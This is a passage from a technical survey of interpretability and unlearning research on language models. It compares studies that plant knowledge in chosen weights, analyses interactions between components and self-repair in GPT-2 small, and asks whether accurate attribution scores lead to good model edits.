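Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, describe the general problem with using one attribution method to grade another. Suppose the first method names ten neurons as the location of a fact. If the second names only two of them, the researcher learns that the methods disagree, but not which is right. If it names all ten, both could be wrong in the same way. *LACUNA* also cites evidence that attribution methods tend to pick out neurons that many memories share, which would make the first method's output too vague to use as an answer key.

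Checking COAR's predictions against real ablations avoids this problem for claims about ablation, but not for claims about where a fact is stored. Ablating a component that only reads out a fact can destroy the answer as thoroughly as ablating the one that stores it, so even perfect predictions of both ablations wouldn't show which component stores the fact.

Experimenters can know the true location by choosing it first and then training the model to store the knowledge there. This is known as oracle localization, and it lets them test whether an edit at the true location works better than one elsewhere. Two groups have done this for unlearning and reached opposite conclusions.

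### Knowledge planted in value vectors

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tried to make two models forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about made-up authors and keep the rest. One was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the other an OLMo model with 7 billion.

Lee and colleagues began with three existing localization methods. They used each method to rank the models' value vectors by relevance to the target questions, then applied NPO to the top 10%. All three methods did worse than choosing a random 10%, on both models and both of the paper's measures. This comparison is slightly unfair to two of the methods, which were designed for other units, such as individual weights.

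The methods might have failed because they picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge themselves:

1. Train the whole model on the questions to be kept. The result is the ideal outcome of unlearning, because it has never seen the others.
2. Pick a random 10% of the value vectors, and train only those on the questions to be forgotten.
3. Unlearn those questions by changing only the same 10% of vectors, or by changing a different random 10%.

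Unlearning usually harms some of the knowledge a model should keep, and a single measurement can make a method look good just because it stopped early. Lee and colleagues therefore tracked forgetting and retention throughout unlearning and plotted one against the other. The scores below are areas under that curve, averaged over five runs, and higher is better. WGA is a form of gradient ascent, DPO is another way of training on bad examples, and RMU scrambles the model's activations on the target questions.

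| Method | Llama, random region | Llama, true region | OLMo, random region | OLMo, true region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The true region did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. The p-values were all above 0.3, so differences this large would often arise by chance. High p-values from five runs don't prove that location makes no difference, but none of the differences was larger than 0.007, whereas the choice of unlearning method changed the score by up to 0.2. The second measure, the quality of forgetting once the model has lost 5% of its general usefulness, was noisier, so a small effect is harder to rule out.

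Lee and colleagues also ran a more direct version on Llama, because one might object that these methods only train the model to give different outputs and never try to restore the planted vectors to their earlier state. They trained the chosen vectors to make every MLP block's output match that of the ideal model from step 1. Vectors in the random region could reproduce those outputs about as well as the vectors that held the knowledge. Different sets of weights can evidently produce much the same computation, as Wang and Veitch also found when they searched for the best edit at random attention heads.

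### Personal data planted in individual weights

LACUNA, Boglioni and colleagues' testbed, contains two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The planted information covers 27 kinds of personal data about made-up people, including their ages, home addresses and spouses' names. The unlearning tests use four of these kinds: email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driving licence numbers. The researchers divided 1,200 of these people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the individual weights in most of the model. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while the ordinary text mixed in could change all the weights. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models didn't memorize the data well enough to be useful.

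Three groups were for forgetting and three for keeping. Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how much unlearning changed it and, in some versions, by whether unlearning undid the original change. They then measured how precisely a method targets the planted weights using AUC, the probability that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. Methods that ignore the true location should get about 0.5, and perfect targeting would give 1.

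They compared three existing methods with an oracle that was allowed to change only the weights in the forget groups. AlphaEdit is a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to edit, and SimNPO is a version of NPO that can change any weight. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

| Method | AUC | Forget set: tokens still right | Retain set: tokens right | Change in MMLU score |
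|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |

None of the existing methods did much better than chance at targeting the planted weights, even though Boglioni and colleagues scored each one in several ways and reported its best result. The oracle could change only those weights, so its high AUC was built in. More importantly, it also removed the email addresses most completely, without harming performance on the retained data. The 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell by 1.5 points with the oracle and by 28.8 with SimNPO.

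The oracle did worse than SimNPO on phone numbers, though. It left 6.3% of the tokens intact in the smaller model and 11.0% in the larger one, while SimNPO left 1.7% and 1.1%.

Boglioni and colleagues then trained the unlearned models further on other people's data and counted how many forgotten profiles resurfaced. For email addresses, the fewest resurfaced with the oracle, somewhat more with SimNPO, and many more with the other two methods. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO prevented resurfacing as well as the oracle did, although it had barely targeted the planted weights. Precise targeting is therefore clearly linked to lasting removal for only some of the data. The researchers describe their test as straightforward, and a more demanding one might show a difference between SimNPO and the oracle for phone and licence numbers too.

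LACUNA also can't show whether component attribution would find the right place in an ordinary model. The planted weights are scattered at random, so a row of 4,000 weights would contain about 200 from each of the six groups. Every neuron and head holds some of each group's data, so no list of components could single out one group. In early trials, Boglioni and colleagues planted data in whole heads and neurons instead, and the models memorized it about as well. A version of the testbed suited to methods like COAR therefore looks feasible.

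### Why the two tests may disagree

The most important difference between the two studies is the control. Lee and colleagues changed only the location, keeping the unlearning method and the number of vectors the same. LACUNA's oracle had a better location than the three existing methods, but it also used a training objective that none of them did, gradient difference. Boglioni and colleagues don't report running gradient difference on a random set of weights of the same size, or on all the weights, so we can't tell how much of the oracle's success came from knowing the location. Some of it may have come from the objective, and some from leaving 85% of the eligible weights alone, which might protect a model's general abilities regardless of which 15% are edited.

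Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Where Identity Lives*, though without planting knowledge in chosen weights. They took models that answer questions about pictures, trained them to recognize made-up people, and then tried to make them forget some of those people. Causal tracing pointed to a band of early-to-middle MLP layers. To check whether these layers store the information, the researchers copied weights from the trained model into the original one, which had never seen the people. Copying the MLP weights alone restored about 80% of what copying both the MLP and attention weights restored, and the layers that contributed most overlapped with those that tracing had found.

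Ko and colleagues then applied NPO to equal-sized sets of MLP layers in the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 84.0% of questions about the target people and 83.4% of questions about the people it was supposed to remember.

| MLP layers trained | Right answers, target people | Right answers, other people |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tracing effect | 50.0% | 76.8% |
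| Middling tracing effect | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Lowest tracing effect | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Random | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Only edits to the layers with the highest tracing effect produced substantial forgetting without great damage. This is the best evidence for the third view from a model whose knowledge had not been deliberately confined to chosen weights. However, each row is a single point on a trade-off, and Lee and colleagues warn against comparing such points. The edit to random layers destroyed the model, but a gentler edit to those layers might have done better. The traces were also averaged to choose one set of layers for everyone, so the result doesn't contradict what Hase and colleagues found about individual facts.

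Another possible explanation is that LACUNA kept its retained profiles in separate weights. An edit confined to the forget groups' weights can't change those weights, but an edit to random weights probably would. Lee and colleagues trained the whole model on the questions to be kept, so that knowledge could be anywhere, including in the true region. Editing the true region was therefore no safer for that knowledge than editing a random one.

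Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether this kind of separation matters. They trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles but varied how much of the training pushed biology into its own heads and neurons. They applied the same three unlearning methods to every model, without specifying where the biology was. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the most separate biology lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects under two of the methods. Under the third, the loss was 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped.

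This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Wybitul and colleagues measured how separate the models' activations were, not their weights, and they acknowledge that the different training may have changed other things too. Their result also suggests that some of the benefit of separate storage doesn't depend on the editor knowing the location.

The experimenters also planted the knowledge in different ways. Lee and colleagues added it in a short extra round of training, after the model had learned everything else. In LACUNA, the personal data was mixed with billions of tokens of ordinary text, and training on that text kept changing the same weights. It's hard to say which is closer to normal training, where any weight can change. Lee and colleagues chose 10% partly because the model then learned about as well as it did when all its weights could change, but they warn that their findings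 may not apply to normally trained models.

The size of the units is a less convincing explanation. Lee and colleagues chose whole value vectors, while Boglioni and colleagues chose single weights. But a random selection of single weights includes some from nearly every part of the model, which should make it easier for other weights to compensate. Based on unit size alone, we would therefore expect location to matter less in LACUNA.

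Finally, the two studies put different weight on hiding knowledge and removing it. When Lee and colleagues edited the random region, the vectors that held the knowledge did not change, so restoring the edited vectors would bring back all the answers. The equal scores therefore show that editing either region can suppress answers equally well, but not that both edits remove the information. LACUNA's resurfacing test is closer to a test of removal, and in that test editing the true location helped with email addresses but not clearly with numbers. Location may matter little when the goal is only to change a model's output, but more when the information must be removed.

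### Deciding in advance where knowledge will go

The strongest results for known locations come from models that developers trained with removal in mind. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only these reserved parts. They switched these parts off while training on some of the other articles, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Wybitul and colleagues later used this method to vary how separate biology knowledge was from the rest of their models.

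After training, an ablation edit removes the biology by setting the reserved weights to zero. At any given level of performance on general subjects, the edited model was worse at biology than a model trained without the biology articles. One reason is that classifiers mislabel some articles, so filtering leaves some biology in the training data. When the model has reserved weights, training still tends to store much of the biology from mislabeled articles in them.

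The removal was also hard to reverse. The edited model needed further training on 92 million tokens of biology to match an ordinary model, while a model treated with RMU, which tries to remove knowledge after training, needed only 13 million. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained with a stricter filter needed 92 million. By this measure, zeroing the reserved weights removed biology about as thoroughly as leaving it out of the training data.

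Besides knowing where the biology knowledge was, Shilov and colleagues trained the rest of the model to cope with the ablation. Lee and colleagues did not do this when they planted knowledge in value vectors. Training took about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance, and developers have to decide before training what they might want to remove.

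## Do the effects of components add up?

An ordinary model, unlike the one Shilov and colleagues prepared for ablation, is not trained to work with components missing, so an editor who wants to ablate eight filters together needs to predict their joint effect. COAR does this by summing the eight filters' scores, which works fairly well for random sets. But an editor picks components because they contribute to the same behaviour, and such components are the most likely to depend on one another.

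### Interactions

Let effect(S) be the amount by which the output falls when we ablate the set S, so effect(S) = f(z, ∅) − f(z, S). The interaction between two components u and v is

I(u, v) = effect(u, v) − effect(u) − effect(v).

If the two effects add up, the interaction is zero. It is positive when ablating both components does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, as with a component and its backup, and negative when ablating both does less. Suppose u passes a signal to v, and ablating either one lowers performance by 3 points because it blocks the signal. Ablating both also lowers performance by 3 points, not 6, so the interaction is −3.

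Pairs don't always complete the sum. If any one of three components is enough to produce an output of 1, ablating one or two of them changes nothing, so every single effect and every pair interaction is zero. Ablating all three costs 1. That loss is a three-way interaction, meaning what remains of the joint effect after we subtract the single effects and the pair interactions. Continuing in this way for larger groups gives

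effect(S) = the sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of S,

where I(T) for a single component is just its effect. The formula is always exact, but for 11 components it has 2,047 terms. Summing leave-one-out effects keeps 11 of them.

### A correlation of 0.9998 and a tenfold error

If either of two redundant components is enough to produce an output of 1, leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, as in the earlier made-up network. A regression on random ablations, with each component ablated independently 5% of the time, gives each a score of 0.05. It therefore predicts that ablating both would lower the output by 0.10, when it would actually lower it by 1.

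If we add 100 independent components that each contribute 1 to the output when present, the regression scores all of them correctly. On new random sets, the output has a variance of about 4.75, of which the forecasts fail to explain only 0.0023, because both redundant components are missing in just one run in 400. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes is about 0.9998, compared with 0.31 for the redundant pair alone. But the forecast effect of losing the pair is still ten times too small.

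Ablating more components per run doesn't solve the problem, because no additive scores can correctly forecast both the loss from ablating one member of the pair and the loss from ablating both. If each run ablated 50% of the components, each member would get a score of 0.5. The forecast for ablating both would be exactly right, but the forecast for ablating only one would be 0.5, when the true loss is 0.

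Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove a rule that explains the high correlation. If each component independently stays on with probability p, an interaction among k components contributes [p(1 − p)]ᵏ times the square of its average size to the variance of the output. With 5% ablated, p(1 − p) is 0.0475, so an effect of size 1 contributes 0.0475 if it comes from a single component, 0.0023 if it comes from an interaction between two, and 0.0001 if it comes from an interaction among three. A correlation measured by ablating a small random share of the components therefore mostly tests the effects of single components.

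### Backup heads in GPT-2

Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. In the indirect-object task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers measure the margin, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. Three heads called name movers do much of the copying of the right name to the output, and earlier research had identified eight backups for them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, set the outputs of these heads to zero, separately and together. The intact model's margin was 2.57.

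| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the single effects sum to nearly the group's joint effect. The two groups' joint effects sum to 0.58, so the remaining 0.72 of the final loss comes from interactions between name movers and backups. For random sets of the same size, the joint effect was about equal to the sum of the single effects.

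A random set rarely contains heads that depend on each other this much. If we pick 11 of the 144 heads at random, the chance of including any particular pair is about 0.5%. A regression fitted to runs that each ablate 5% of the heads would have no data on the model with all 11 removed, because each run removes only seven. Accuracy on random sets is therefore poor evidence of accuracy on sets of heads that do the same job, which an editor is likely to choose.

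### Backups that look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues also prove that a score can miss a backup completely if it uses only what one component does in the intact model. Their example has a main pathway, a backup b and an irrelevant component n. Let q be 1 when the main pathway is on and 0 when it is off, and let a_b be the backup's activation, which is 1 unless we ablate it. The output is

base + [q + (1 − q)a_b] · w,

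where w is the main pathway's usual contribution. While the main pathway is on, the bracket equals 1 whatever a_b is. Ablating b changes nothing, and the gradient of the output with respect to a_b is zero. The same is true of n, which doesn't appear in the formula at all. If n has the same activation as b, leave-one-out and attribution patching have to give the two components equal scores. But once the main pathway is off, the bracket equals a_b, and ablating b removes all of w while ablating n still changes nothing.

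The proof doesn't cover COAR, because COAR fits its scores to damaged networks. It doesn't cover comparisons between components either.

To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure how much ablating each head changes the model's output, first in the intact model and then with the name movers already ablated. They rank the heads by how much this effect increases. The change in a head's effect equals the sum of its interactions of every order with the ablated name movers, so they don't need to measure each interaction separately. Scoring 141 candidate heads took 283 model evaluations, while measuring only their pair interactions with the three name movers would have taken 567.

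They scored each ranking by the probability that it places a random documented backup above a random other head, where guessing would give 0.5. Their method scored 0.941. The best attribution method that used only the intact model scored 0.665, and single ablations scored 0.603. When they ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method's score fell to about 0.40, so its ranking depends on which heads are missing, not only on how badly the model is damaged. The ranking was less accurate at the top, where the first eight heads included only four of the eight backups.

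Earlier researchers had identified the backups by ablating the name movers, which favours a method that also ablates them. Gong and colleagues therefore chose a second set of five backups without ablating any name movers, and their method did even better on it, at 0.983. The evidence from other mechanisms is much weaker. For these, Gong and colleagues compared the scores with how much repair each head carried out, which they measured by holding the head at its normal output after the ablation. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12.

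One of the comparisons suggests that the intact model contains more information about backups than single ablations reveal. Without ablating anything, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers, and this ranking scored 0.93. However, ablating the top-ranked heads reproduced the effect of ablating the real backups less well.

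### Hidden interactions in activation patching

Interactions also affect the results of activation patching, even though it changes one component at a time. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two directions of patching for the same head. One copies the head's altered activation into the normal run and records how much the margin falls. The other copies its normal activation into the altered run and records how much the margin rises. If the head's effect didn't depend on the rest of the model, the fall and the rise would be equal. The fall minus the rise is the interaction between the head and everything that bypasses it.

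Restoring one of GPT-2 small's name movers in the altered run raises the margin by 2.575, but patching it in the normal run lowers the margin by only 0.294, an interaction of −2.281. The head ranks first of 144 by the rise and twelfth by the fall. By contrast, restoring a head that detects a repeated name does almost nothing, because its contribution depends on other heads that are not working normally in the altered run, but patching it in the normal run lowers the margin. Each way of patching therefore ranks a different group of useful heads too low.

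The choice of prompts controls how large these interactions are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, when the output is a smooth function of the activations, the interaction equals

δ_Mᵀ H δ_B,

where δ_M is the difference between the head's normal and altered outputs, δ_B is the same difference for everything that bypasses the head, and H is the average curvature of the output between them. If the prompts are nearly identical, both differences are small and so is the interaction. On a grammar task where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the indirect-object task, with altered prompts that didn't repeat a name, it was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. An experimenter who uses very similar prompts can thus find little interaction in a model that has plenty of it.

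When an experimenter patches several heads together, the total effect also depends on how those heads interact. The known mechanism for the indirect-object task contains 26 heads. Patching those 26 lowered the margin by 4.75, and patching only the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Adding these effects predicts a drop of 6.19 from patching all 144, about two thirds more than the actual drop of 3.68. The 118 heads raise the margin when the known mechanism works normally, but lower it when that mechanism is missing.

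The results also cast doubt on the list of backups. Three of the eight documented ones had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Another lowered the margin by 0.36 in the normal model and raised it by 0.24 without the name movers. Knowing that two heads belong to the same mechanism is therefore not enough to predict whether or how they interact. Kadu and colleagues, for example, found only a tiny interaction in the well-studied pair they tested. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only an exhaustive search over sets of components is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and no one can do that for a large model.

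### Compensation as a fixed response

Researchers usually discover self-repair by ablating part of a model and looking for components that change in response. Kevin Wang and colleagues found GPT-2's backups this way in 2023. That year, McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between the layers of a larger model and called it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair partly to the rescaling of activations between layers and partly to neurons that oppose an earlier head. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

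Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the ablated component's signal, and that removing the signal releases that opposition. A single ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, so they varied the signal's strength by degrees.

They gave four language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, true and false versions of the same statements. In each model, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to different doses, λ. At λ = 1, a core neuron has its normal activation. At λ = −1 it has the activation it would have on the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two. At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict, and fitted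 a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is the strength and direction of the link to them. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. In the intact model, the component contributes −1, which works against the right verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes 0.5, and at λ = −1 it contributes 2. Someone who compared only the intact model with λ = −1 would think that a backup had switched on, although the component's contribution is the same linear function of λ throughout.

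Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, the direction that looks like self-repair. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Past −1, outside the range of natural activations, the responses levelled off and the lines no longer fit. As Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, the test doses lay between the fitted ones, so the predictions show that the response is smooth, but not that a straight line describes it better than other smooth curves.

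This is more encouraging for an editor, although the effects still don't add up. When the core's dose changes from 1 to λ, the later component's contribution changes by γ(λ − 1), which is an interaction. But a single number, γ, describes that interaction, and an experimenter can measure it with mild changes to a working model. The weights alone give a rough idea of its size. In the four models, the rank correlation between the size of γ and how well the two components' weights line up was between 0.55 and 0.82.

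The effects are simplest with one core neuron and moderate doses. In models with two core neurons, changing both could affect later components by more than the sum of the effects of changing each alone, which suggests three-way interactions. Ordinary ablations can also fall outside the range where the linear relationship holds, because the experimenter chooses the substitute value rather than the dose. In GPT-2 small, replacing one name mover's activation with its average gave a dose outside the natural range for 40% of the prompt pairs. Setting weights to zero, as COAR-Edit does, does not guarantee a dose within that range.

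### Where the accounts of self-repair conflict

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the main heads fail, but Ahmad and colleagues say that no dormant components become active. This matters for editing because a response that is already present can be estimated before the edit, whereas testing single components of the intact model would miss a dormant backup.

The two groups disagree most directly about head 6 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution to the right name rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they ablated the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found that the same head hardly responded, with a slope of −0.012, within two standard errors of zero. But they changed only two of the three name movers, and they measured the head's total effect instead of its direct contribution to the output. When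 they analysed the data with a different reference point, all ten of the later heads they tested had reliable slopes, including this one.

On the question of gradual change, the data from Gong and colleagues fit the dose account well. They reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter and measured the average extra loss from ablating a backup at each step:

| Reduction in the name movers' output | Extra loss from ablating a backup |
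|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The loss rises in almost equal steps, with no threshold at which the backups switch on. It also doesn't start from zero, so these backups, unlike the one in the proof, aren't perfectly dormant.

Reduced opposition to the right name also seems to account for much of the repair. Ablating the name movers removed their direct contribution of 2.52 points in favour of that name. The backups' direct contribution then rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the remaining 133 heads, which had on balance counted against the right name, rose by slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. About half of the compensation therefore came from heads outside the list of backups.

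Some of the opposition comes from heads that suppress names which earlier heads have begun to copy. One of these had the steepest slope in Ahmad and colleagues' test, −0.886, about seven times the next largest. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, measured the same effect by ablating whole groups of heads, replacing their outputs with averages. Ablating two suppressing heads raised the margin by 2.27, and ablating the three name movers lowered it by 0.30. If the effects added up, ablating all five would have raised the margin by 1.97. It rose by only 0.14, because the suppressing heads had much less to suppress without the name movers. This interaction was larger than the one between name movers and backups, whether Erramilli replaced the outputs with averages or zeros.

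Most likely, backups and suppressing heads both contribute to self-repair, and their responses are graded. Gong and colleagues' evidence that the backups matter doesn't depend on whether these heads were dormant. After ablating the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight documented backups at their normal outputs so they couldn't respond, and the margin fell by a further 0.57.

### Fitting interactions directly

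If interactions are predictable, an attribution method could include them in its predictions. Erramilli tested this by ablating random selections of heads from the three groups in GPT-2 small. An additive formula based on the number of heads ablated in each group explained 75.2% of the variance on unseen selections. Adding a term for the interaction between name movers and suppressing heads raised this to 88.7%, and adding terms for the other two pairs of groups raised it to 90.7%.

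Those three terms were easy to estimate because earlier research had sorted the heads into groups. Without such groups, every pair of components may need its own term, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. A model with 64 components has 2,016 pairs, and a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters has about 258 million. COAR had 100,000 records per photograph for that network, far too few to estimate every pair by ordinary regression.

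Finding interactions takes far fewer measurements if only a few of them matter. Erramilli built an artificial system of 64 components in which only four of the 2,080 possible single and pair terms were not zero. A method that searches for a small number of important terms found the interacting pairs and accurately predicted the effects of new interventions, using 64 to 72 measurements in which several components changed at once. Testing every pair separately would have taken 2,016 measurements. Additive methods explained less than half of the variance however well they were fitted, because they have no term for interactions. However, this result only shows what is possible when interactions are rare, as Erramilli designed them to be.

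In real models, the benefit of pair terms varies widely. Ma and colleagues worked with features, which are directions that a separate network learns to identify in a language model's activations. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed random subsets, and fitted formulas to 256 of the results. The additive formula needed 17 coefficients and the pairwise one 137. The additive formula already did very well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual outputs across 18 combinations of model and task. Pair terms raised this to 0.996. In another experiment, they added combinations of 16 fixed directions to a Llama model's activations to change its answers to exam questions. The additive formula did much worse there, with a rank correlation of 0.59, which pair terms raised to 0.78.

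*Structure is not mechanism* (2026) reports a larger gain in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences. The experiment covered ten rows of weights, including two already known to interact strongly. Summing the effects of ablating each row alone gave an R² of −0.023 on unseen combinations, slightly worse than predicting the average every time. An additive formula fitted to joint ablations reached 0.517, and a formula with pair terms reached 0.888. Fitting to joint ablations recovered much of what the leave-one-out sum missed, but a large part of the remaining error came from interactions that no additive score can represent.

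Interactions among more than two components take even more computation to estimate. Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, criticise methods like COAR for assuming that effects add up, and estimate two-way and three-way interactions with a small network trained to imitate the original. They studied classifiers of particle jets, and perturbed the particles in the input instead of components of the model. They used 50,000 perturbations per jet to fit interactions among at most 32 particles, whereas Shah and colleagues used the same number of runs per picture to score 2,306 filters individually.

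An additive formula is enough for some behaviours. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Erramilli found that such a formula, calibrated with a few measurements, explained 98.3% of the variance in how strongly the model refused requests, and adding pair terms did not detectably improve it. Erramilli recommends starting with an additive formula, testing it on new interventions of the size the editor intends to use, and adding interactions only if a consistent error remains. For an ablation edit, the test should include sets of components from the top of the ranking, because random sets seldom contain the combinations for which the formula is most likely to be wrong.

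## Does accurate prediction lead to good edits?

Someone who uses attribution to choose an edit compares the predicted effects of many possible edits and makes the one that looks best. Predictions that are accurate on average may not be accurate enough for this, even where effects are roughly additive, because the result depends on the error for the chosen edit.

### How much accuracy would be enough

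Let g(z, C) be the forecast of f(z, C), the output on example z after ablating the set C. Suppose the forecast is never wrong by more than η, either for any set the editor might choose or for the intact model. The forecast change is g(z, C) − g(z, ∅), and the true change is f(z, C) − f(z, ∅). Each number in the first expression is within η of its counterpart in the second, so the two changes differ by at most 2η, and so do their sizes:

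−2η ≤ |f(z, C) − f(z, ∅)| − |g(z, C) − g(z, ∅)| ≤ 2η.

The bound still holds after averaging over examples. Shah and colleagues call an edit (ε, δ)-effective if it changes the output on average by at most ε for reference examples and by at least δ for target examples. If the forecasts imply that an edit is (ε, δ)-effective, then it is actually (ε + 2η, δ − 2η)-effective.

Suppose the predicted change is 5 points on the targets and 0.2 on the references, and η is 0.5. The true change is at least 4 on the targets, but could be as much as 1.2 on the references. The intended effect is therefore at most a fifth smaller than predicted, while the side effect may be six times as large as predicted. So the errors have to be small compared with the side effects an editor can tolerate, which is a much stricter requirement than being small compared with the intended effect.

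An editor can halve the uncertainty by running the intact model, which replaces g(z, ∅) with its true value. The errors can be large on some examples as long as their average size on the chosen set is at most η. By a similar argument, if the editor picks the set with the highest forecast target output, the result is at most 2η worse than the best available set would give.

In the made-up network with four components, the forecasts for pairs and for the intact network are each wrong by up to 2 points, so the predicted change between them could be wrong by up to 4. The largest actual error is 3 points. The scores predict that ablating A and D will lower the margin by 3 points, but ablating them leaves the margin unchanged.

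### What a correlation leaves open

Shah and colleagues report correlations, which don't depend on scale and so don't bound η. Even with a perfect correlation, an edit predicted to lower the margin by 6 points might lower it by only 3. Such an error doesn't affect the ranking of edits of the same size, but it matters when deciding whether the best one is good enough to use.

COAR's records don't determine how large an effect to expect from an edit. They determine the scores only up to an additive constant c, which changes the predicted drop from ablating k components in the intact model by kc. A natural choice of c puts most scores near zero, but the records can't be used to check whether it is right. Including runs that ablate different numbers of components would solve this problem.

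A correlation also averages over random sets, whereas an editor picks the components with the most extreme scores. Among thousands of filters, those with the highest scores tend to be ones whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose that none of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters had any effect and that every score was pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score would still be about 4, and the eight highest would add up to about 29. The scores would therefore predict a large effect from ablating those eight filters, even though the true effect would be zero.

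COAR's scores predict unseen ablations, so they are not pure noise. But they still contain some noise, so selecting the filters with the highest scores tends to pick ones whose effects are overestimated. If the true effects and the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread, a filter's true effect is on average half its score. Averaging over ten target pictures reduces errors that differ from picture to picture, but not errors that all the pictures share, such as a missed backup. The edit that corrected the misclassified pen had only one target picture, so it did not benefit from averaging.

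The chosen sets are also much smaller than the sets used for fitting. The table is a calculation from the published figures.

| Edit | Components ablated in each fitting run | Components ablated by the edit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 1,136 | 3 | 379 |
| Chain-link fence | 1,136 | 8 | 142 |
| CelebA | 1,136 | 26 | 44 |
| Waterbirds | 1,136 | 210 | 5 |
| CLIP | 2,488 | 300 | 8 |

If 100,000 runs each ablate a random 5% of the filters, about a dozen should ablate all three pen filters. The chance that even one run ablates all eight fence filters is about four in a million.

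If the scores were fit on smaller ablation sets, they would describe a nearly intact network, as the editor needs, but they would be much noisier, which would make selection error worse. With only eight filters ablated in each of the 100,000 runs, each filter would be off in about 35 runs instead of 5,000.

Shah and colleagues' edits worked, often on images they hadn't used to choose the components, so the highest scores must have reflected real effects. A correlation measured on random sets of components would not have been enough to show this.

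### Choosing an edit for GPT-2

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) directly tests whether better predictions lead to better choices. The first task uses the indirect-object sentences and 13 of GPT-2 small's heads: the three name movers, the eight backups and two suppressing heads. The goal is to find a set of heads whose ablation lowers the margin by a chosen amount, such as 1 point. The editor must use the same set for every prompt, and the loss is the average distance between the actual drop and the target.

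Erramilli measured the average effects of 160 sets and fitted several formulas to them. He then used each formula to choose from 320 new sets, divided into ten batches of 32. Each formula was used once per batch for each of three targets (0.5, 1 and 1.5 points), which gave 30 choices. The table compares two of the formulas. One has a score for each head, and the other counts the heads ablated in each of the three groups and includes interactions between the groups.

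| | One score per head | Groups with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting average effects | 0.486 | 0.395 |
| Chosen sets: distance of the average drop from the target | 0.491 | 0.350 |
| Chosen sets: extra loss from variation between prompts | 0.525 | 0.666 |
| Chosen sets: total loss | 1.016 | 1.015 |

The formula with interactions predicted average effects 19% more accurately, but its choices were only 0.1% better. Both sets of choices were slightly worse than leaving the model alone, which would have had a loss of exactly 1, the average of the three targets.

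The middle rows of the table explain why. The loss of a set splits exactly into two parts:

average |drop − target| = |average drop − target| + extra loss from variation.

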